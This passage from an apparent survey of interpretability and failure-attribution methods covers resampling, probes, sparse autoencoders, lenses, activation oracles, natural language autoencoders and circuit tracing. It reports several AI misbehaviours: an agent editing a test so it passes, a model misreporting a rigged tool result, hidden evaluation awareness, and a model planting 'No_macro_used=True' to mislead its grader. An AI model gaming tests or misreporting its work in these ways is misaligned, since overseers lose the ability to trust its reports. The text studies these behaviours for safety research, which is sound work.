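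Another approach is to replace a step with a better one. In *CausalFlow* (2026), Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues had a language model propose three small corrections to each step of a failed run, and held a step responsible if any correction turned failure into success. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs, but they re-executed the corrected runs only on the programming benchmark. On the other three benchmarks, they used a model's prediction of the outcome. On the programming benchmark, their method repaired 41% of failures, while asking the model to criticise and rewrite its own answer repaired 80%, though with larger changes. A successful correction also doesn't prove that the step was the original mistake, because correcting a later step can sometimes make up for an earlier mistake.

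These methods mostly compare how runs end, because runs can diverge quickly after a single change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the first action that a web-browsing agent had chosen and let the agent continue. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time. The two runs were soon on different parts of the website, which left little but their outcomes to compare.

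### Scoring the past without re-running it

Qian and colleagues avoid new runs altogether. Their method takes the action the agent chose and computes how probable the model would have found it after each earlier event:

ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)  and  gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

Here a is the action, C₁ to Cᵢ are the events so far, and gᵢ is the gain from event i. If reading a file raises the probability of the test edit from 2% to 40%, the gain is ln(20), or about 3. Computing the gain requires no tools and far less computation than finishing thousands of runs, because the model only scores existing text.

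Within an event that has a large gain, the method scores each sentence by how much the action's log-probability falls when the sentence is removed, and by how much of that log-probability remains when the sentence is the only context. In one test, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 office chair. The method traced the recommendation to the user's report that an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice, had helped them earn $800.

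In 94% of tests, the method's top-ranked sentence was among those that human annotators thought most likely to have caused the action. The tests used only eight runs, all built for the purpose. The result shows that the method agrees with human judgement, but both could be wrong in the same way.

The method can also miss early causes. If a misdiagnosis at step 6 leads to the test edit only because several repairs fail afterwards, the edit's measured probability may not rise until those repairs fail. Resampling from step 6 could reveal the whole effect. The investigator also needs the model's probabilities for a complete action, which many commercial services don't provide.

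### Asking a model which step was to blame

A still simpler method is to give a language model the log of a failed run and ask where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test this. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled the decisive error in each failed run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Labelling took hours, and the annotators did not always agree. The best methods in 2025 named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

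Newer models are considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the shorter runs, which average 9 steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which average 29. The percentages for the longer runs appear to be based on only 28 runs, so a single run changes a model's score by almost four percentage points.

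The step that decided the outcome is hard to find partly because the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. In one of its examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and then spends many steps trying to recover. The failed recoveries are more conspicuous than the click, so a method that judges each step separately tends to choose one of them as the deciding step.

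Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, try to solve this by first having a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another compared two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong count. The table included *Demon Slayer*, but the comparison left it out, so the method correctly identified step 16 as the error. At best, the method found the right step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs, compared with 17.9% when the same model read the whole log and answered.

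Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), by Liu, Xi and colleagues. They replayed the start of a successful run, inserted an error and let the run continue, producing 12,326 failures with a known cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark includes an inserted error only if it turned success into failure, so the labels are based on actual interventions. Deng and colleagues' method reached 80.3% on 300 of the text runs, compared with about 70% for plain prompting. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs on the grounds that attribution on them was nearly solved.

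That conclusion now looks premature. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that used only the words of each step to classify it. In two of the benchmark's agent systems, it found the inserted error in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of those systems, the written reasoning also happened to stop at the error. Models trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost perfectly on that system, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

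Xu and Gao also examined a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with agents' own mistakes. A word-based classifier found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, an older model, found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. High scores on inserted errors are therefore weak evidence that a method can diagnose real failures. A fairer estimate of accuracy on natural errors is about half.

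In the delivery-date case, blame assignment might never begin, because it requires a failure to explain and the run ended with every test passing.

### Searching thousands of transcripts

To find such a run in the first place, a user can search large collections of transcripts with Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce that uses language models to read them. The user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, such as "the agent changes a test instead of the code", and gets the matching passages. The search can show whether the edit at step 41 was a one-off or something the agent does regularly, and it can turn up runs that nobody thought to inspect.

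Gao and colleagues instead built a tool that labels each turn from a fixed list of behaviours and quotes the words in the transcript that justify each label. For one bug-fixing run of 16 turns, it produced 53 labels and a short history: the agent searched for the bug, hit two dead ends, found the right file, then wrote and submitted a fix. Readers can quickly check a label against its quotation, but the quotations don't show behaviour that the tool failed to label.

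The researchers also applied 2,289 labels to 16 successful and 16 unsuccessful runs by the same agent. With groups that small, only large differences can be distinguished from chance. If a behaviour appeared in 10 of the 16 failures and 6 of the 16 successes, the difference would be 25 percentage points with a standard error of 17. Even a reliable difference would only be an association, so it is sensible to use these tools to pick steps to resample.

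### What can go wrong when an investigator re-runs an agent

Macar and colleagues say the main limit of resampling is the amount of computation it takes. Sampling 100 continuations from each of 41 steps means 4,100 partial runs. If each takes ten minutes, explaining one edit takes 683 hours of agent time. Halving the standard error requires four times as many runs. A developer can use far fewer runs by trying ten continuations at every fifth step and then concentrating on the part of the run where the edit rate changes. With ten per group, though, the standard error in the step 12 example would be 18 points.

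The investigator must also restore the agent's environment to its state at the chosen step. That is easy for a folder of code, but a website may have changed, and a sent email can't be taken back. Shah's demonstrations use mocked tools and exclude real tools with side effects. Other investigators have a language model make up the tool results, which can change what the experiment finds. If a simulated test runner wrongly reports that an honest repair has worked, the agent will stop there, and the rate of test edits will fall for a reason unrelated to step 12. An agent might also notice that the results are fake and behave differently.

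Resampling gives its clearest answers when one step matters a great deal, but sometimes no single step does. Macar and colleagues showed this with planted hints like those used in tests of faithfulness. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that didn't mention the hint, and copied progressively longer pieces of it into a prompt without the hint. Across 40 questions, the more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had affected many small choices, such as whether to reconsider; the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted reasoning. An investigator who removed sentences from this reasoning one at a time could find that none mattered much and wrongly conclude that the reasoning had no effect.

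The cause may also be in the earlier text that resampling leaves unchanged. If the developer's original request made passing the tests sound more important than fixing the function, the agent may edit the test about as often whatever it writes at step 12. So if every step tested has only a small effect, that is a reason to edit the request, or something else the agent read before the first of those steps.

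Deleting the original cause may still not be enough, because later text can preserve its effects. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) studied a coding agent that had decided on a way to change how a program copies text. The researchers shortened the agent's context and removed the reasoning that stated this decision, but kept its visible messages and tool calls. The agent kept to its plan in 40 of 70 runs. In one remaining message, it had said it would check how two parts of the program were connected, which made sense only if the plan was possible. The agent repeated or paraphrased this message in 28 runs and kept to the plan in 21 of them, compared with 19 of the other 42. In the delivery-date case, a later message such as "checking where the Tuesday in the test comes from" could have the same effect, so the developer would need to remove it as well as step 12.

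## What do a model's activations show while it works?

Resampling can show that step 12 made the test edit more likely, but not whether the agent believed the test was out of date or had found an excuse to change it. The agent could write the same sentence in both cases, so any difference between them at that moment would be in its activations.

Reading activations matters more as models put less of their reasoning into words. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from the long-term aim of fully understanding a network to projects that could help safety within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations.

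A reading method turns the thousands of numbers in an activation into something a person can use. The simplest methods produce one probability, and the most open-ended produce several paragraphs of text. A method with more possible outputs can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but it also has more ways to produce false findings.

### Probes

A probe estimates one property chosen in advance, such as whether the agent is about to edit a test. It usually takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and turns the sum into a probability:

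p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant added to the weighted sum. The sigmoid function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%.

To train such a probe, the developer would collect a few thousand moments from past runs, save the activations from each, and label whether an edit followed. Software then adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The model doesn't change. The developer has to test the probe on fresh runs, because a probe with 5,000 weights can usually fit 1,000 examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Running the probe takes so little compute that a company could apply it to every token an agent reads or writes.

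An accurate probe shows only that a property is associated with the model's activations, which is the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. The model might not use the property. For example, if an agent mostly edits tests late in long runs, a probe could predict those edits from text length alone, because the activations carry some information about length. Altering that part of the activations might not prevent any edits.

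### Sparse autoencoders

A developer has to know what to look for to use a probe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. Inspecting the model's individual units would reveal much less, because an interpretable feature is typically a combination of very many units, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

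The SAE first computes the strength f of every feature and then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)  and  ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be switched off at any moment. In the standard version, training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Raising λ leaves fewer active features, which makes the list easier to read but loses more of the activation. Some versions drop the sum and allow only a fixed number of active features.

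This objective doesn't include human concepts. Many features still seem to match one, but they come without names, so researchers usually collect the passages on which a feature is most active and have a language model summarise what they share. The resulting label is a guess, so an investigator who uses it is trusting both the guess and the SAE.

### Reading an agent before it calls a tool

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) combined SAEs with probes to read an agent's state just before it acts. They used two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, with recorded multi-step tasks from an NVIDIA dataset. At each step, they cut the record off before the next action, averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens at several layers, and passed the averages through SAEs. One probe used the resulting features to predict whether the step needed a tool. Another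 classified the upcoming tool action as low risk (looking something up), medium risk (creating or writing something) or high risk (logging in, sending messages outside or running dangerous commands).

The tool-need probe was right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, while guessing would be right on about half. For GPT-OSS, it correctly flagged 760 of the 1,027 steps that needed a tool and wrongly flagged 225 of the 966 that didn't.

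The risk probe scored higher, with 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma, but most actions were low risk, so labelling every action low risk would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%. The GPT-OSS probe's results on high-risk actions are more informative. It found 49 of the 69 and wrongly labelled 20 other actions high risk. A company could use it to pick actions for a person to review, as long as it had some other protection against the 20 high-risk actions the probe missed.

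Tatsat and Shater also replayed tasks with GPT-OSS choosing the actions. The model failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of those failures. The probe also flagged about three-quarters of all the steps that needed a tool, so its output apparently depended little on whether the model was about to call one. Its training labels came from the correct next action in the dataset, not from the model's own choices. It may have detected the kind of request, which a classifier reading only the conversation might do just as well. The results therefore don't establish that the model knew it needed a tool and failed to act on that knowledge.

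The most useful features fit that suspicion. For GPT-OSS, their labels include "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which describe what people ask about. Setting the top ten features to zero reversed the probe's prediction on 4 of 10 test steps. For Gemma, removing 200 features reversed only 1 of 10. Tatsat and Shater removed the features only from the probe's input, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment shows what the probe depends on, not what makes the model call a tool.

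They then tested the probes on another benchmark without retraining them. The tool-need probe matched the correct answer on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. But the agents' error rates imply that about 88% of the steps needed a tool, so always predicting "yes" would have done about as well as the GPT-OSS probe and better than the Gemma probe.

On the original dataset, probes on raw activations were more accurate than probes on SAE features. Tatsat and Shater prefer the SAE version because a reviewer can see which features set off a warning. This is useful for Gemma's risk probe, whose top features concern passwords and logins, but less useful for GPT-OSS, where one of the top risk features is labeled "motivation / overcoming challenges".

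### Reading words from the middle of the network

A lens describes an activation with words from the model's own vocabulary. At the last layer, the model multiplies its activation by a matrix, W, to get a score for each token it might write next. The oldest lens, the logit lens, applies W to an activation from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. Its results are unreadable in earlier layers because a model represents the same information differently at different depths.

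In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For every layer, they computed an average Jacobian J from that layer to the last:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

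lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The average covers a thousand texts, every position t in them, and every position t′ at or after t. The norm step rescales the result, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. Averaging is meant to separate the model's general tendency to mention a concept from its use of that concept in a particular text, since a Jacobian from a single text would mix the two.

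When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five, but the words near the top of the J-lens lists included "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". With other inputs, the lists reflected a bug in code the model was reading and a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material from outside) in its search results. The method is interesting to someone investigating an agent because these words didn't have to appear in the output.

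Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations, and only a few of those directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all activations that are sums of a few of these directions with positive weights. When they suppressed this part of Claude's activations, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. So the J-space seems to hold material that the model works with, beyond what it is about to write. They compare it to the global workspace, which, according to a theory in neuroscience, makes a small selection of the brain's information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether anything in the model resembles subjective experience. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache that grew out of exchanges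 with Anthropic, describes several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace.

In safety tests, the lens's word lists sometimes included "fake" or "fictional" although the model hadn't written that it suspected a test. Removing those representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because changing the representation changed the model's behaviour. Researchers had also deliberately trained two models to have flaws. The lens produced words such as "reward" and "bias" for the one that exploited errors in its grader, and "secretly" and "trick" for the one inclined to write malicious code.

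However, a list of words doesn't show how the words relate to each other. If "test", "wrong" and "Tuesday" all ranked highly just before step 41, the agent might have concluded that the test was wrong, or that changing it would be wrong. The lens also covers only single-token concepts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to longer phrases. It checks the readings by swapping in a different activation to see whether the ranking of the same phrases changes.

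Averaging causes other problems. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it picked up the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably. Even a clean average describes what an activation does across many texts, so it could miss something that affects the output only in unusual circumstances, and agents often misbehave in such circumstances.

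### Activation oracles

A developer who wants to know how concepts are related needs an answer in full sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert the activations into the oracle's prompt, where the numbers for ordinary tokens would go, and add a question. They train the oracle on tasks with known answers, such as describing a hidden instruction, classifying the text that produced the activations, or predicting the words before or after that text.

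In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested oracles on models and questions unlike those in the oracles' training data. One model had learned to play Taboo by leading the user to the word "tree" without writing it. Given that model's activations, the oracle produced both the secret word and the aim of the game. Adding more varied training data consistently improved the oracles.

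For the delivery-date case, the developer could give an oracle the activations from just before step 41 and ask, "Does the agent think the test is wrong?" A yes might result from a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that text alone. The agent had already written at step 12 that the day in the test might be out of date. An oracle that recovered this remark would answer yes, and the developer would learn nothing that wasn't already in the transcript. To reduce such problems, the paper proposes giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions, and training it on text that the studied model wrote.

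The wording of a question can also lead an oracle to a particular answer. When Anthropic researchers trained simple oracles of their own, small changes of wording shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction. Asked to explain a model's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently invented an unrelated story about a memorable brand name.

### Natural language autoencoders

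The same researchers also developed a method that doesn't require asking a question about the activation (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They trained one model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They reasoned that if the activation can be recovered from the description, the description must contain much of the information in it.

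Both parts of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description and nothing else, and a final linear step turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. Training minimises

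L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where z is the verbalizer's description of h, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate.

The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary regression, since its output for each description can be compared with the original activation. The verbalizer's output is a series of sampled words, which can't be adjusted smoothly to reduce the error, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It generates several descriptions of an activation, each description z receives a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖², and training makes the higher-reward descriptions more likely.

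To measure progress, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An NLA that always guessed the average activation h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions left out 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

The reward does not require the English to be true or even readable. The verbalizer and reconstructor could improve their score by developing a private code, and in some early experiments the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had been shown truncated texts and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cutoff. Training on these summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, the researchers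 also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from its initial writing style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that this discourages descriptions that only the reconstructor can use. The penalty keeps the output legible, but the descriptions read like accounts of a model's thoughts partly because the training examples did.

The researchers tested whether the descriptions still carried information in a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

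They also used five tests in which they could work out beforehand what an activation should contain. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all improved on these tests during training, though some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. These results are good evidence that training for reconstruction makes descriptions more informative. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they can't show that a description contains anything a reader of the transcript would have missed.

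### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic found evidence of that kind when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt entirely in English. In one such conversation, the model replied in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The word alone doesn't seem to explain the reply, because the NLA descriptions referred to Russian at earlier tokens, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply began and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

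In the NLA's output, the model seemed fixed on the idea that the user's real first language was not English. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated prompts into English and left the matching responses in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which confirmed the hypothesis independently of the NLA.

In another case, an agent misreported a tool's result. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code-running tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the disagreement. According to the NLA descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and drew on that answer afterwards. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model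 registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method that traces which features contribute to an output also indicated that the model computed 491 early and relied on it more than on the tool's result. It's less clear whether this second method supports their reading of the word "deception", which rests mostly on where the word appeared.

The most important use was to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, that behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. In the blackmail test described earlier, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone. In one run it never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but the NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

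To see how common this was, researchers in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took 50 random tokens from each run and had a language model check the 50 descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness. One positive description was enough to mark the run. The share of marked runs was 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned a test, and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, it was below 1%. The share exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion.

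Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect the belief and measured whether the rate changed too. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all of them, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They also pushed the activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being told about a test, and the rate rose or fell accordingly. This second check is weaker than it looks, because an NLA should detect an added pattern that means "this is a test" even if its readings of unaltered activations are unreliable.

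The percentages are hard to interpret on their own, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare one evaluation or condition with another. Each run has 50 descriptions, so if one description in a thousand wrongly indicated that the model suspected a test, about 5% of runs would be marked by mistake. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that errors are rarer than that, at least on everyday text. Some of the descriptions counted as positive are also weak evidence. One for SWE-bench reads "consistent with swebench task format", but a model can recognise a task's format without concluding that its actions have no real consequences. The NLA also missed some suspicions. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected it, and even tokens right next to the written suspicion produced descriptions that didn't mention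 it.

A similar reading from a later model is closer to the invented test edit. Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one anyway and put a variable named "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. It didn't explain why in its output. The NLA descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

### Checking a description

NLAs also produce invented details. One description of the activations for a short rhyme quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. An investigator can catch an invented quotation by checking the transcript, but can't check a sentence about a grader the same way, because no transcript records the model's thoughts.

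Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the claims they could check, hoping to learn which others to trust. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. For example, an NLA correctly identified the subject of a passage about Korean historical records but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to determine whether any single claim was true.

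The team looks for repeated themes and ignores isolated details. This is sensible, but it assumes that claims about the model's thinking are wrong in the same way as claims about the text. A mistaken theme could also recur if the verbalizer makes the same wrong inference from similar activations.

A high reconstruction score (FVE) is by itself poor evidence that an NLA's description is true. Other researchers, working with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, started an NLA on entirely implausible statements instead of sensible summaries. After training, 99.3% of its statements were still implausible, yet it rebuilt the activations almost as accurately as an NLA with a normal start. A reconstructor can evidently learn what a false sentence stands for. It is unknown whether the same would happen with a model the size of Opus 4.6.

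An intervention gives better evidence. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change of the same kind, so the part of the activation that the NLA described as a reward did influence the answer. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and didn't appear when the researchers used the public version of the service. In a similar experiment, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description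 of a half-finished rhyme changed the rhyme only about half the time.

A description can also be accurate but only repeat the context, as with text inversion in oracles. NLA descriptions sometimes quote the context word for word. At fewer than 500 tokens, they can't reproduce all of a long context, but a good paraphrase may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. If an NLA described the agent at step 41 as "treating the expected day as out of date", it may only be paraphrasing step 12. One check is to delete the remark at step 12 and any later text that depends on it, run the model again up to the agent's edit, and see whether the description still refers to an outdated test. In the Russian case, the references to Russian appeared before the obvious cue and remained when it was removed, so they are unlikely to be a paraphrase of that cue.

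An NLA's failure to describe something is weak evidence that the model's activations don't contain it, because each NLA reads only one layer and the choice of layer can determine what it finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on a model with a planted motive to exploit known errors in its grader. Descriptions from an NLA just before the middle of the network included terms for this motive, and helped automated auditors identify it more often than they did without an NLA. Descriptions from an NLA two-thirds of the way through covered some of the model's odd habits but not the motive that connected them.

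Compute also limits the search. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read longer transcripts in full. Agents' runs are often much longer, so the developer would have to choose a few passages, perhaps by running a probe that needs little compute on every token, or by resampling to find the steps where the edit became likely.

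## Can the computation behind a decision be followed step by step?

The developer might learn from the activations at step 41 what the model represented when it changed Tuesday to Monday, but not how it computed this from the words in its context. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace that computation. They look for the parts of a network that pass information to one another on the way to an output, and they check their account by changing those parts and observing the effect on the output.

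### Activation patching

The simplest method is to copy activations from one forward pass into another. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An investigator saves the activations from the first prompt, runs the second prompt again, and overwrites the activations at one layer and one position with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", those activations carried the information that decides the city. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information is and at which layers it moves between positions.

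A patch rarely switches the answer completely, so researchers often measure how much of the difference it restores:

recovery = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Here P is the probability of "Paris", the clean prompt is the one about the Eiffel Tower, and the corrupted prompt is the one about the Colosseum. If P is 90% on the clean prompt, 2% on the corrupted one and 68% after the patch, the patch recovers 75% of the difference. In another version, investigators corrupt part of a single prompt with random noise and restore its original activations piece by piece.

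Unlike a probe, patching tests causes directly, but it needs a well-matched pair of prompts. Aghzal and colleagues give the example of "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The key to the cabinet is on the table", which line up word for word and differ in one respect. In the invented test-edit example, the developer could make two versions of the context at step 41, one with the rule about test files in the summary and one with a harmless sentence of the same length instead. Patching could then show where the rule's influence travels, but not what the activations there represent. It would also miss any cause that the developer hadn't thought to vary.

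### Circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that needs only one prompt and labels the steps. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information within each position.

Since an MLP's individual units are hard to interpret, the researchers train a substitute for the MLPs called a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from features, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what will come out, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one:

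aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)  and  ŷₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ Dₖ→ₗ aₖ

xₗ is the vector of activations entering layer l, aₗ is the vector of feature strengths, and ŷₗ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. Training sets the matrices E and D. JumpReLU works like ReLU, except that it sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features.

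Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. On an 18-layer test model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports 59% agreement for Goodfire's own replacement model.

A copy whose output differs from the original's this often can't be used to explain a particular decision. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study. They keep the original model's attention patterns and add "error nodes" that make up for the transcoder's errors. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and the input to each feature is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier features.

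A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

A feature's contribution to another feature is its strength times the weight of the connection between them. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to that feature's input. An attribution graph shows all these contributions, from the words of the prompt to one output token.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Software prunes the graph to the parts that matter most for the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. It can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and researchers then group related features by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for this slow step, though its method does not use the features' positions or their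 influence on each other.

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tested such hypotheses on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". A weaker path led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and switched on California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did use the state as an intermediate step, although it never wrote the state's name.

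The graphs can also contradict a model's account of its own computation. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that it ended in 5. When asked how it had reached 95, Haiku's explanation was the textbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Haiku had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, and it had no reason to hide its method.

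### Planning a rhyme

In the best-known result, Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

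If those features were a plan, changing them should change the ending. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended its line with "a powerful habit". The researchers also suppressed the features for both candidate words and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token after another. This affected the final word only when they did it at the newline.

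The plan influenced the rest of the line too. The "rabbit" features promoted "like" through features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that led naturally to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. With the "green" feature added, for example, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

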